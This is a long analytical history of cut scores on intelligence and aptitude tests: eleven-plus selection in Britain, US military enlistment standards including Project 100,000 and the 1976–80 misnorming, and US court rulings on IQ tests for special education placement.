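The best defence of the intelligence test was that the alternatives were worse for poor children. Fees had certainly been worse. Intelligence tests allowed J. L. Gray and Pearl Moshinsky to show in 1935 that working-class children with high IQs had less chance of a secondary place than fee-paying children of lower ability. The other papers in the eleven-plus may also have put working-class children at a greater disadvantage than the intelligence test did. In 1954 the social psychologist Hildegard Himmelweit wrote of "suggestive evidence" that they did relatively less well on the attainment tests, which made up about two-thirds of the examination.

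The sociologists Jean Floud, A. H. Halsey and F. M. Martin studied boys' chances of a grammar school place in south-west Hertfordshire and Middlesbrough. Conner and Lofthouse reprint part of their conclusions in *Social class educational opportunity*. Boys of different classes had markedly different chances in both areas, but the places corresponded closely to measured intelligence. On the whole, examiners were not passing over high-scoring working-class boys in favour of low-scoring middle-class boys.

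Hertfordshire had dropped its intelligence test by 1957, according to Hansard, and relied on the other papers and on teachers' opinions. Floud and Halsey found that working-class children won a smaller share of the grammar school places afterwards. One change in one district is weak evidence, but this result would be expected if teachers' opinions and English papers favoured middle-class children more than the intelligence test did.

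Brian Simon, an educationist and a leading opponent of selection, argued in 1953 that the questions in the intelligence test favoured middle-class children too. He cited a study by Halsey and L. Gardner of 700 boys in Greater London, in which the sons of semi-skilled and unskilled workers made up less than a quarter of the pupils in the grammar schools. Halsey and Gardner pointed to the "crucial role" of intelligence tests in this. Simon may well have been right about the questions, but that would not refute the defence, since a biased test can still be less biased than whatever replaces it. The defence shows only that an authority which insists on selecting should probably keep the test, not that selection was fair to children whose homes and primary schools had already put them behind.

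### The turn to comprehensive schools

Vernon led the British Psychological Society's inquiry into selection (1957). Its members rejected the theory that intelligence was wholly inherited and called any irreversible separation of children at eleven or earlier "psychologically unsound". They preferred a common school up to at least thirteen, if the public would accept it. They also thought the problems came largely from the English class structure and parents' ambitions, which no new test could remove.

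Conservative ministers nevertheless defended the grammar schools. Horsbrugh told the Commons in 1952 that she would rather see mistakes in selection than expand comprehensive schooling before anyone had tried it. In 1955 her successor, David Eccles, stopped a reorganization in Manchester four days before the start of term, and the city had to arrange a selection test hurriedly. But by the early 1960s more than half of local authorities were starting to plan comprehensive schools, and in 1965 a Labour government asked all of them for such plans.

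Research on coaching and misallocation weakened the case for the eleven-plus, but resentment of the secondary moderns probably mattered more. In Nottingham in 1954, 2,716 children competed for 447 grammar places, so even a perfect test would have rejected as many of them as the real one did. Because the middle class was growing but the supply of grammar places wasn't, more parents who expected their children to pass saw them fail. Some children who had failed later did well in public examinations at sixteen, which convinced their parents that the test had been wrong.

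### Burt's twins

Burt's best-known evidence that intelligence was inherited came from identical twins who had grown up apart. In 1955 he reported a correlation of 0.771 between their IQs on a group test, based on 21 pairs, and in 1966 he reported exactly the same correlation for 53 pairs. Kamin, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that coincidences like this were not credible. Burt's official biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, concluded in 1979 that the twin data were fraudulent. Fletcher (1991), in *Science, Ideology, and the Media*, set out the case as a trial and cross-examined the accusers, including Kamin and the journalist Oliver Gillie. The figures can't be used as evidence, whether Burt invented twins or kept very careless records.

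The eleven-plus cannot have rested on this fraud, although some accounts suggest it did, because Burt published the disputed twin papers from 1943 onwards and the Spens committee had reported in 1938. The committee relied on Burt's theory, which other psychologists of the time shared, though not all. Godfrey Thomson, for example, thought environment accounted for at least half the variation in scores.

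Selection did not strictly depend on the theory either. A test can predict how children will do at grammar school whether their ability comes from their genes, the books at home or a good primary teacher. Innateness mattered for the further claim that the prediction could be treated as permanent without losing anything. Simon pointed out that schools had helped to make this claim look true. They put children into fast and slow streams, taught them different things, and then took the stability of their IQs as proof that intelligence was fixed. By the time Kamin attacked Burt's figures, most authorities were already abandoning selection for other reasons.

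### Where selection survives

Wales no longer has state grammar schools, but England still has about 160, and a few counties still test most of their children. Entry remains strongly related to family background. A study summarized by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) compares results on each part of the eleven-plus with the same children's scores in national tests, to find out where poorer children fall behind. It also examines whether panels of head teachers, who review children near the pass mark, help or hinder the poorer ones. Hertfordshire's decision in the 1950s raised much the same questions, but this study has far better data.

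Researchers can also use the pass mark to estimate how a grammar school affects a pupil's results. Pupils just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a large difference in their later results would suggest that the school caused it. FFT Education Datalab, in *The lucky children who just get into grammar schools* (2015), compared such pupils from just over 500 primary schools in selective areas. Those who just got in did not appear to achieve more than classmates who just missed. Broader comparisons have found that grammar pupils score between a third and two-thirds of a grade higher per subject than similar pupils in comprehensive schools, and that secondary modern pupils score perhaps a tenth of a grade lower.

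These results can both be right, because a grammar school may help its strongest pupils more than those who only just got in. Some of the children who just missed a place may also have gone to private schools, which would hide part of the benefit. But if the result for borderline children holds up, the children who were hardest to classify had little to gain academically from a grammar school place, so the examination's random errors did less harm to grades than parents feared.

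## Enlistment cut scores in the US military since 1966

An organization that turns away everyone below a cut score seldom learns how those people would have performed. The Ellis Island doctors had this problem with the immigrants they certified. The US military has twice been able to find out, because it admitted hundreds of thousands of men it would normally have rejected. It did so deliberately between 1966 and 1971, under Project 100,000, and accidentally between 1976 and 1980, because it converted test scores to percentiles incorrectly.

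### The Armed Forces Qualification Test

The Army gave Alpha and Beta to men it had already inducted. The services did not begin using an aptitude test to decide who could enter until the Second World War, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) replaced that test in 1950. Today's AFQT combines the four parts of the longer Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) that cover arithmetic reasoning, mathematics, vocabulary and reading comprehension.

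The score is a percentile, so an applicant with a 31 did about as well as the person ranked 31st from the bottom in a group of a hundred. Scores were originally compared with those of the men serving in 1944. In the 1980s the Pentagon replaced that group with a national sample of young men and women. Officials divide the scale into categories. The right-hand column converts the percentiles to IQs.

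| Category | AFQT percentile | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 122 and above |
| II | 65–92 | 106–121 |
| III | 31–64 | 93–105 |
| IV | 10–30 | 81–92 |
| V | 1–9 | 80 and below |

The services had evidence that low scorers were harder to train, but the cut score changed mainly with the demand for soldiers. During the Second World War it fell as low as about the 5th percentile. Congress set it at the 13th in 1948 and lowered it to the 10th in 1951, during the Korean War. After that war, some services raised theirs to the 31st percentile.

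### Project 100,000

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, believed the test was keeping out capable men. In August 1966 he argued that it reflected the language and values of affluent Americans, and that poor young men who failed it could succeed with better teaching. From that October the services accepted high-school graduates who scored 10 or higher. Non-graduates needed at least 21, but those who scored between 10 and 20 could still qualify by passing further tests.

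In *Reassessing Project 100,000*, Warne (2026), the psychologist who led the replication of Beta, reviews the scattered military research on the project. By the end of 1971 the project had brought in 341,127 men, 91 per cent of them under lower test standards and the rest under lower medical standards. Of the men with low scores, 62 per cent were between the 10th and 15th percentiles. The typical recruit read at a sixth-grade level, about that of an eleven-year-old. More than a third of the recruits were Black, compared with 11 per cent of the population.

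The military compared the men's early careers with those of other personnel who entered at about the same time.

| Outcome, all services | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Of these, passed training for their assigned job | 90% | 96% |
| Minor punishment in first two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court martial in first two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
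| Reached the fourth enlisted grade or higher in 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

On these figures, about 85 in every 100 project men passed both stages of training, compared with 94 in the comparison group. The old cut score would have turned away all 100, avoiding 15 failures but losing 85 men who passed. That might be a reasonable trade in peacetime, with plenty of better-scoring applicants, but it is a poor one when units are short of men.

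Results worsened as the war wound down. In the year to June 1970, 12.4 per cent of project men failed basic training, compared with 4.4 per cent of the others, and the Marine Corps discharged 37.8 per cent of its project men early. The services needed fewer people by then, and officers who had to reduce numbers often removed low scorers first. Some of this attrition was therefore due to the men's scores rather than their performance.

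The men also passed partly because the military gave them easier jobs. When the Navy put 30 of them through a sequence of courses in repairing airframes, more than 85 per cent had to repeat each of the last two courses. Despite extra help, six (20 per cent) failed the final course, compared with the usual 1.2 per cent. They came closest to the other trainees in practical work such as shaping metal. In a larger Army study of tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks, men in Category IV did worse than higher scorers on hands-on tasks straight after training. Among the crewmen and cooks, the gap took five or more years of experience to close. Supervisors still rated most men in every category satisfactory.

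This evidence is better in one respect than the Army's from 1918, because McNamara ordered that supervisors not learn who belonged to the project. In 1918, psychologists had sent test grades to the camps before officers judged the men. But McNamara's supervisors may have known that their superiors wanted the project to succeed, which would have encouraged generous ratings.

Warne concludes that the project disproved McNamara's belief about training and that low intelligence imposes stubborn limits. The first conclusion is mostly right. A few months of instruction didn't reveal a large reserve of hidden talent, and although over 80 per cent of the men in remedial reading classes reached the fifth- or sixth-grade target, their work showed little lasting benefit. The data don't fully support the second conclusion. A man who reads like an eleven-year-old will struggle with a technical manual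 whether the cause is his general reasoning or his schooling, and the project did not separate the two. The project showed that AFQT scores predict performance, which justifies using them for job assignments but doesn't explain why some men scored low.

McNamara had also hoped service would lift the men out of poverty. Researchers compared low-scoring veterans with similar men who had not served, and at age 24 the veterans earned 7.5 per cent more if they had finished high school and 12.8 per cent more if they had not. But a study in 1986 and 1987 found 16 per cent of project veterans unemployed, compared with 3 per cent of non-veterans, and the project veterans in full-time work earned 28 per cent less an hour. Men were not randomly assigned to the project, so the later gap may reflect differences that existed before they enlisted. Even so, the two studies together give little support to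 McNamara's hope. Half of the veterans said the military had helped them in life, and 14 per cent said it had harmed them.

### Claims about deaths

Critics have often said that the project supplied cannon fodder for Vietnam. A 2015 book by Hamilton Gregory gives 5,478 deaths, or 1.6 per cent of the men, but the number comes from an unnamed "former insider" and Warne could not verify it. According to an unpublished report, 0.4 per cent of the men who entered in 1969 had died by the end of 1970. That rate would mean about 1,365 deaths across the whole project. Warne thinks this is probably too low, and the 1969 entrants missed the deadliest year of the war.

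The only direct comparison concerns the Marines. Of project men who joined for two years between October 1967 and February 1968, 4.82 per cent died, compared with 4.17 per cent of a random sample of other men who joined that March. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The reported significance level implies that the data are compatible with a death rate among project men between about a tenth lower and two-fifths higher than among the others. That counts against any claim that project men died at several times the normal rate, at least in the Marine Corps.

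But seven in ten project men went into the Army, where low scores made a combat job more likely. A low score could therefore have raised a soldier's risk of death even if he was no more likely to die than other infantrymen. Warne also argues that most project men almost certainly never served in Vietnam, because the Army never had more than 20 per cent of its strength there. But that is the share present at one time, and a larger share passed through. A tour normally lasted a year, so if men served for two years, a constant 20 per cent could mean that 40 per cent of them went. The share would be higher still for men in combat jobs. Warne's conclusion may be right, but this argument does not make it almost certain.

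### The norming error of 1976 to 1980

The military introduced new forms of the ASVAB for all services in January 1976 and had to decide what percentile each raw score represented. Testers could not give the new test to the servicemen of 1944. In such cases, they give one group both the new test and an older one whose percentiles are known, then match the two score distributions. If a fifth of the group score 20 or less on the new test and a fifth score at or below the 25th percentile on the old one, they set a raw score of 20 on the new test at the 25th percentile.

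This works only if the results on the older test are sound. If many people in the group had practised the older test, so that the bottom fifth reached the 40th percentile on it, a raw score of 20 on the new test would count as the 40th percentile for every later applicant, including those who had never practised.

In 1976 there was no obvious older test to compare the new forms with, because the services had stopped using a common test in 1973. According to *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993), they improvised, comparing the new forms with one older test among Navy and Air Force recruits and with a different one among low-scoring applicants. They did not at first try to link the results accurately to the 1944 norms. The new scale overstated low scorers' percentiles by 15 to 17 points. An applicant who belonged at the 16th percentile appeared to be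 at about the 32nd and moved from Category IV to Category III. An applicant at the 5th percentile, whom the law barred, appeared to be at about the 21st.

Signs of trouble appeared by April 1976. That September the Pentagon issued a revised scale, but it lowered scores only in the top three categories, while the most serious error was at the bottom. *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, an account by CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses), describes how General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of Marine recruit training, took the problem to CNA analyst Bill Sims. According to their scores, the latest recruits were the brightest ever, but the drill instructors found them "really slow".

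By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl thought it reasonable to trust an IQ score over the opinions of three teachers. In this case the instructors were right, and retesting the recruits would not have helped, because they would have received the same inflated percentiles again. But such opinions were not reliable on their own. Officers blamed Project 100,000 men for poor discipline in Vietnam, yet none of the Marine commanders a historian later interviewed could say for certain that any particular man had been part of the project.

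Sims's group reported in January 1979 that the original scale had been much too easy and that the revision had only partly corrected it. A second report in May identified major errors at the low end. The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so wrong and ordered further studies. An Army research institute confirmed the error in October, and three more studies did so the following spring. Testers produced the final correction by linking the 1976 forms to a Vietnam-era AFQT, using samples of high school juniors and seniors. The Pentagon adopted the new scale in October 1980, four and a half years after the first warning. Sims had also found recruiters coaching applicants and worked out a way to identify them.

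CNA counted about 360,000 people who had enlisted even though their correct scores should have kept them out. Warne gives 423,590, a figure taken from an earlier history of low-scoring recruits. Both figures exceed the total for Project 100,000. Under the corrected norms, 46 per cent of Army recruits in 1979 were in Category IV.

These recruits could have been a fairer test of the cut score than McNamara's, because neither they nor their instructors knew they had scored below it. Warne reports that performance in the forces deteriorated noticeably in these years, though it had not under Project 100,000. Other changes probably contributed. The draft had ended in 1973, and by 1979 only 64 per cent of Army recruits had finished high school. Not finishing high school was a predictor of early discharge, separate from test scores.

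Congress responded in September 1980 by limiting the share of recruits from Category IV, according to the history of the law in govinfo's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons*. The cap was 25 per cent across the armed forces for two years, then 20 per cent in each service. In 1981 Congress also barred people without a high-school diploma who scored below 31. By 1987, 95 per cent of recruits were in Categories I to III, though a weak job market and better veterans' benefits had helped attract them.

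The correction affected Black applicants most. Angrist cites an estimate that 41 per cent of the Black men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980 would not have qualified under the traditional standards, compared with 26 per cent of all men who enlisted. Using the error as a natural experiment, he also found that for every 1,000 applicants disqualified in each group, enlistments fell by about 477 among white applicants and about 575 among non-white applicants. Qualified non-white applicants were more likely to go through with enlisting, so a forecast based on test scores alone would have underestimated the fall in non-white enlistments.

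### Comparing scores with work

During the 1980s the services asked Congress for money to recruit more high scorers, but could not say how many they needed when Congress asked. The National Research Council observes that the services had defined a recruit's quality by aptitude scores, and that the link between those scores and job performance was largely unknown. Instructors at the technical schools had usually wanted cut scores at which about 90 per cent of trainees would pass. But trainees who pass a course may not do the job well, and written tests may predict classroom results better than skill at repairing an engine.

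The Pentagon therefore launched the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project, a large criterion study that used hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches a soldier carry out tasks from his own job and scores each step. The researchers found that AFQT scores were positively related to hands-on performance across a range of military occupations, the evidence that McNamara's sceptical officials had found lacking in the 1960s.

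A positive relationship between test scores and job performance is not enough to set a cut score, which also depends on what it costs to attract higher scorers and how much damage a mediocre cook or radar technician can do. Suppose the AFQT has a correlation of 0.40 with a hands-on test. An applicant at the 20th percentile on the AFQT then has about a 36 per cent chance of doing the job better than the average young person would, and one at the 65th percentile has about a 57 per cent chance. That difference is worth paying for in a service that recruits tens of thousands of people a year, but it is a weak basis for predicting how well any one of them will do.

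### Preparatory courses and the legal cap

The Army missed its recruiting targets in 2022 and 2023, falling about 15,000 people short in 2022. It opened a preparatory course in July 2022, and the Navy followed in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026) describes the academic version, which teaches low scorers for three weeks and can be repeated for up to 90 days. Army recruits enter with scores of 21 to 30 and go on to basic training if they reach 31.

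In December 2023 Congress cut the cap on Category IV recruits to 4 per cent of a service's intake, although the secretary of defense may raise it to 20 per cent by notifying Congress. A service that exceeds 10 per cent must run a preparatory course under rules set by law and report the results. The dispute is over which score to count when recruits enlist with a 25 and leave the course with a 35. The services used the second score, which kept these recruits out of Category IV.

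The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, objected to counting recruits by their second test scores in its *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (2025). The law limits how many people can be "originally enlisted" with low scores, and these recruits had already signed their contracts when they took the second test. By their first scores, more than 10 per cent of the active Army's recruits were in Category IV. The Army replied that it was following Pentagon guidance.

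A second report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025), gives the Navy's figures for the half-year to March 2025. Of 24,388 recruits, 2,763 (11.3 per cent) had enlisted with Category IV scores, but the Navy's method gave 7.2 per cent. Both figures were above the 4 per cent cap, and the Navy had not asked permission to exceed it that year. Only the higher figure required the Navy to run a course under the legal rules. The Pentagon answered that the law does not specify which test counts, and that including successful graduates in the count would defeat the purpose of the courses.

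The inspectors also found reasons to doubt the second scores. Army rules require six months between tests, but the course allowed a retest after as few as seven days. Until February 2024 the course used only one version of the test, and trainees repeating the course mixed with new arrivals. Drill sergeants held study sessions for the test they supervised. Ordinary applicants whose scores jump by 20 points or more must take another test to confirm the result, but trainees on the course did not have to.

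Repeated testing raises the pass rate even if nobody cheats or learns anything. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.95 and a recruit's typical score is at the 25th percentile. On the IQ scale he is 2.7 points below the cut score, and the standard error is 3.35 points, so he has a 21 per cent chance of passing one retest by luck. The course allows three retests, which gives him a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once. The Army reports that 92 per cent of its academic students graduated, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Most of them must have learned some arithmetic and vocabulary, or something about the test.

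Early attrition figures do not show which score is the better guide. In the Army, 15.3 per cent of recruits from the academic course dropped out of basic training, compared with 11.3 per cent of those who took no course. In the Navy, 0.7 per cent of academic graduates failed basic training and 10.6 per cent left within the next six months, compared with 10 per cent and 0.6 per cent of regular recruits. Total losses were about 11 per cent for both Navy groups. The Navy's graduates had also passed an extra round of selection, because about half of the students on its academic course in the summer of 2024 never went on to basic training.

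A better test would compare graduates who scored 35 after the course with ordinary recruits who scored 35 at the start. If the two groups do their jobs equally well, the later score should count. If the graduates perform more like ordinary recruits who scored 25, the cap should be based on the earlier score. As of January 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no study of the graduates' job performance.

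On 18 December 2025, a week after the second inspection report, Congress changed the law to let services leave course graduates out of their count of low scorers if they reach a score of 31 in the fiscal year they enlist. The amended text, in Counsel Stack's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons*, also requires services to report the percentage of low scorers before and after the course. But the exemption applies to courses "established pursuant to this section", and the section requires a course only once a service's low scorers exceed 10 per cent. The section does not specify whether graduates of a voluntary course count towards that 10 per cent by their first score or their second, the point on which the inspectors and the Pentagon had disagreed.

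The Army plans to keep its Future Soldier Prep Course even though recruiting has recovered (Seck, 2026, *Army's Future Soldier Prep Course here to stay amid recruiting boom*). The Marine Corps has no such course and is looking for measures to use alongside the ASVAB. Its senior enlisted Marine, Carlos Ruiz, says the score is not the only indicator of success (Seck, 2026, *Move over, ASVAB?*).

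## American courts and IQ tests for special education, 1967 to the present

The armed forces could check a cut score against how well recruits did their jobs. American schools that used IQ scores to choose pupils for special classes rarely checked whether the pupils learned more there. In the 1960s and 1970s, parents asked federal courts to intervene. Two judges considered largely the same tests and heard several of the same expert witnesses, but reached opposite conclusions less than nine months apart.

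The first major ruling, *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), concerned Washington, D.C., where schools sorted pupils into ability "tracks". In *Racial Discrimination in IQ Testing*, Wade (1980) explains that the city adopted tracks after the Supreme Court ended legal segregation in its schools in 1954. The tracks tended to put Black pupils in the lower levels and white pupils in the honours level. The lowest track taught basic occupational skills and offered few remedial classes. Judge J. Skelly Wright abolished the tracks, largely because they relied on IQ and aptitude tests to predict what each child could achieve.

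### IQ scores and special classes in California

In 1947 California began funding classes for children it called "educable mentally retarded" (EMR), whom the law considered unable to profit from ordinary teaching. Children usually entered between the ages of eight and ten, according to *Larry P. v. Riles* (Peckham, 1979), the ruling that later restricted the IQ tests. The state told teachers in a handbook that reading, writing and arithmetic were not goals in themselves. A child placed in these classes by mistake would therefore fall further behind, and the placement would then seem correct. In Riverside, fewer than one in five of the children ever returned to an ordinary class.

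The classes held about 57,000 children in 1968–69. Roughly a quarter were Black, compared with 9 per cent of all pupils, so Black children were more than three times as likely as other children to be in the classes.

In 1969 the state required schools to use an IQ test from an approved list. The official who compiled the list was not a testing expert and mainly chose the tests that schools already used most. Districts had set cutoffs from 75 to 85, but in 1970 the legislature set a statewide cutoff of about 70, with an allowance for measurement error. Such allowances later became an issue in criminal law. Schools were also supposed to consider a child's history and behaviour outside school. State investigators who examined 47 files in San Francisco found an IQ score in 46 but a request for information about everyday behaviour in only 23.

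Black children scored about 15 points lower than white children on average. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, about 37 per cent of Black children and 9 per cent of white children score below 80, a ratio of four to one. Below 70, the proportions are 16 and 2 per cent, and the ratio rises to seven to one. If scores alone had decided placements, lowering the cut score would have increased the Black share of the classes. Instead, the Black share fell from 27 to 25 per cent between 1969–70 and 1972–73, while enrolment fell by nearly 40 per cent. Teachers' decisions about whom to refer, and other people's judgements later in the process, must also have affected placements.

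### *Larry P. v. Riles*

Six Black children in San Francisco sued over the use of IQ tests for special education in 1971. Judge Robert Peckham temporarily restricted the tests in San Francisco in 1972 and throughout California in 1974. He gave his final ruling in October 1979.

Peckham used the word "bias" in several senses. He thought some questions depended on culture. One asked what a child should do if a much smaller child started a fight, and Black six- and seven-year-olds gave the "wrong" answer more than twice as often as white children. He also criticized the norms. Publishers had first standardized the tests on white children, and they kept most of the questions unchanged when they added Black children to the norm groups in the 1970s. David Wechsler, who devised the most widely used children's scale, had warned in 1944 that his norms did not apply to Black Americans.

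Peckham also wrote that an unbiased test of ability or potential should produce the same pattern of scores in different groups. Publishers had adjusted the Stanford-Binet until boys and girls did equally well, but had never tried to equalize scores by race. By Peckham's standard, however, an accurate test of what children have learned would be biased whenever schools had taught one group less. Peckham himself cited an estimate that disadvantaged Black children in California learned about 70 percent as much in a year as middle-class white children.

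His ruling did not depend on that definition. Federal regulations required that tests be "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used", and Peckham held that California had to prove that they were. The purpose was to identify children who could not profit from ordinary classes even with extra help, and the state's experts were unwilling or unable to say that the tests did this for Black children. California argued that scores predicted school performance, though past schoolwork predicted it better. Peckham answered that an employer may reject someone who is likely to work badly, but a school may not stop teaching a child academic skills because he is likely to be a poor student.

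Peckham's argument about more severe disabilities was weaker. Black children were not overrepresented in classes for more severely disabled pupils, and he took this as a sign that something was wrong with EMR placement. But severe disability usually has a physical cause, as Wade notes, and seems to occur equally often in every social class and ethnic group, so we can infer little from it about how common mild disability is.

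Peckham barred California from using standardized intelligence tests, without the court's approval, to identify Black children as EMR or place them in EMR classes. To get approval, the state would have to submit separate evidence that the tests were valid for Black children and for white children. He also ordered schools to reassess every Black child already classified as EMR. He said his ruling was not a final judgment on the scientific validity of intelligence tests.

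### *PASE v. Hannon*

In Chicago, 3.7 per cent of Black pupils and 1.3 per cent of white pupils were in similar classes. Parents in Action on Special Education (PASE) sued, together with two Black children. Both had spent several years in the classes before a reassessment found that they had normal intelligence and learning disabilities.

In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (Grady, 1980), Judge John Grady found neither side's experts convincing, so he went through the three tests himself, question by question. He considered a question biased if its content put Black children at a disadvantage. He judged eight questions on two versions of Wechsler's scale, and one on the Stanford-Binet, to be biased or at least suspect. They included questions about the colour of rubies, the meaning of "C.O.D." and which of two pictured people was prettier. Another asked what the stomach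 does. A psychologist testifying for the parents said that many Black children answered "It growls" because their families were too poor to feed them properly.

Grady thought that nine questions would rarely change a placement. A child who missed one could earn points on others, and a sensible psychologist would ask what else the stomach did. He knew that Black children averaged lower on every question, and he doubted that test-makers could have written hundreds of questions without a single fair one. He thought poverty was a better explanation, because it deprived many young children of intellectual stimulation. He also rejected the comparison with boys and girls. The sexes had differed on only about thirty Stanford-Binet items, roughly half in each direction, whereas removing every item with a racial gap would leave no test.

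This is a good answer to the claim that white culture had shaped each question separately. It is less convincing against a disadvantage that affects the whole test, such as inexperience with pencils, which probably hindered some of the recruits who took Beta.

Grady also disagreed with Peckham about the burden of proof. He read federal law as requiring that the placement process as a whole not discriminate, and he left it to the parents to prove that the tests were unfair. Before a Chicago school placed a child in a special class, a teacher had to raise the concern, a psychologist had to recommend the class, and a staff conference had to consider the case. The parents' statistician, Richard Berk, had studied 6,000 children whom school psychologists examined between 1973 and 1976. The last column of the table below is the share of children placed divided by the share recommended.

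| IQ | Recommended for special class | Placed | Placed, as a share of those recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 81% | 54% | 67% |
| 60–64 | 88% | 62% | 70% |
| 65–69 | 88% | 56% | 64% |
| 70–74 | 78% | 48% | 62% |
| 75–79 | 46% | 32% | 70% |

Grady concluded that a low score did not by itself determine placement, since many low scorers stayed out of the classes. But at every level of IQ, about two-thirds of the children whom psychologists recommended entered them. If scores had an undue influence, it was probably on the psychologist's recommendation, which every placement required. The figures can't show that psychologists relied on IQ too heavily, because children who really could not cope would also tend to score low. Grady also mentioned that Chicago had fewer seats than children who needed them, so some of the recommended children who stayed out may have lacked a place.

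The cases of the two children who sued complicate both sides' arguments. They were placed in the wrong class partly because of low scores, but the psychologist who found the mistake relied largely on a Wechsler test. They did well on some parts of it and poorly on others, which suggested a learning disability. He did not attribute the original mistake to racial bias.

*Discrimination Law—Standardized Testing* (Sipperly, 1981) argues that Grady should have examined how Chicago's classification system affected Black pupils instead of the wording of the tests, which nobody had validated for placing children under that system. The two judges disagreed about the facts, but so little research existed on the children at issue that whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

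### Detecting bias

Psychometricians, who study how tests work, object that reading questions is a poor way to find biased ones. A reader may flag a question that is no harder for the group it seems to penalize and miss one that is much harder for that group.

The usual check compares children from different groups who have the same total score. Suppose 80 per cent of white children and 50 per cent of Black children pass a question. If Black and white children with equal totals pass it equally often, the question is in line with the rest of the test, but if the Black children pass it less often, something about it may be putting them at a disadvantage. Neither judge had such an analysis, because the publishers had not systematically compared Black and white children's answers question by question. Even this check would miss a disadvantage that ran through the whole test, because that disadvantage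 would lower the totals too.

Finding that kind of disadvantage requires an outside measure, such as later school marks. A test underestimates Black children in this sense if they later earn better marks than white children with the same scores. Neisser and colleagues reported in 1996 that Black students did no better than their scores predicted and, if anything, slightly worse. This is good evidence that the tests do not generally underestimate how Black students will perform in American schools as they are. However, comparing scores with marks would not reveal a disadvantage that lowered both.

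Peckham had instead compared how strongly test scores correlated with marks in each group. In one study of 201 Black and 430 white children, the correlation for Wechsler scores was 0.14 for the Black children and 0.25 for the white children. In another, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.46. He concluded that the tests were less valid for Black children. A lower correlation does mean that predictions are less accurate, but it doesn't show that they are too low. The gap in the first study could also easily be due to chance, since samples of that size would produce a gap at least as large nearly one time in five even if there were no real difference. Robert Thorndike, a psychologist testifying for the state, added that Black children's scores were less spread out, which reduces a correlation.

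The gap in the second study is harder to dismiss. All four correlations were also low, and the highest accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in marks. Peckham was right, too, that hardly anyone had studied primary-school children with scores between about 55 and 70, the group whose placement was in dispute.

### Whether the classes helped

A test can predict failure equally well for every group without showing that a child will learn more in a special class, particularly one that spends little time on reading and arithmetic. Neither California nor Chicago gave the court a comparison of similar children taught in special and ordinary classes. A witness for the Chicago parents thought the special curriculum suited children who were genuinely retarded, and Peckham acknowledged that abolishing the classes without improving teaching elsewhere could hurt some pupils.

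A National Research Council panel published *Placing Children in Special Education* in 1982. One of the report's editors was Samuel Messick, who argued that a test's validity includes the consequences of using it. The panel concluded that unequal proportions in special classes are a problem when children are placed there because of poor teaching or invalid assessment, or when the classes themselves teach badly. It wanted schools to try other ways of teaching a child in the ordinary class before referring him, and to use assessments that helped teachers decide what to do next.

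This was a better question than whether the percentages matched. If the classes were bad, admitting more white children would have equalized the numbers without helping anyone. But the panel's approach requires more of schools than changing tests does, because they have to show that their teaching works.

Asa Hilliard, a psychologist who had testified for the children in *Larry P.*, made a similar point in an opinion article, *Conflicting Ideas on the Banning of Intelligence Tests* (1987). He wrote that there was little or no evidence that testing and placement benefited pupils of any race, and concluded that IQ testing had no place in schools. This conclusion goes beyond his evidence, since a lack of studies showing a benefit does not show that there is none, and the two Chicago children had benefited from a more careful use of the test.

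### The California ban since 1979

A federal appeals court upheld Peckham's order in January 1984 by two votes to one (Foster, 1984, *Court Finds I.Q. Tests Racially Biased for Black Pupils' Placement*). Judge Poole, who wrote the decision, agreed that California had to prove the tests valid for placing Black children, and that showing that they predicted school performance in general was not enough. But he rejected the finding that Wilson Riles, the state's superintendent of schools and the only official to appeal, had discriminated intentionally. By then California's districts had stopped using the EMR classification.

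In 1986 Peckham extended the ban to Black children referred for any kind of special education. A group of Black parents sued in 1988 to get their children access to the tests. Education Week (1992) reported that Peckham had lifted the 1986 order, which left the 1979 ban in place. The appeals court unanimously agreed with him in September 1994, but the state education department announced the next day that the ban on testing Black children remained, according to Education Week (1994). Education Week also reported in that article that the judge never decided whether the tests were racially biased, although he had plainly called them biased in 1979.

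The state interpreted the ban broadly. A California Department of Education list of tests prohibited in special education assessments of Black pupils includes the Stanford-Binet, Wechsler's scales, and Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that require no words.

The department's more recent guidance is narrower. *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022), a memo to local directors, states that the 1979 injunction is still in force. The injunction covers EMR placement and its "substantial equivalent", but the EMR category no longer exists and the court has never held hearings on what would count as equivalent. The state has never used the procedure for getting a test approved. The memo does not say whether a school may give a Black child an IQ test to assess a learning disability, though it notes that schools can assess one without an IQ test. One permitted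 method is to look at how the child responds to extra teaching, which is close to what the 1982 panel wanted. The department last reviewed the memo in March 2024.

The ban's effect on racial disparities appears to have been small, at least at first. In January 1975 California stopped using IQ tests for EMR placement of children of any race. Peckham gives figures for twenty districts where 80 per cent of the state's Black pupils lived. Black children made up 50 per cent of new placements there in 1973–74 and 46 per cent in 1976–77, still far above their 27.5 per cent share of enrolment. There was no comparison group, so even this small fall may have had other causes.

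By California's count, the Black share of all EMR pupils in the state was 25 per cent in both 1968–69 and 1976–77, but a federal count shows a fall from 27 to 17 per cent between 1974–75 and 1976–77. The number of Black children in the classes did fall, from about 14,600 in 1968–69 to 7,300 in 1973–74 and 4,900 in 1976–77 on the state's figures. Three-quarters of that decline came before the statewide suspension of the tests, during years when California lowered the cut score and retested the children already in the classes.

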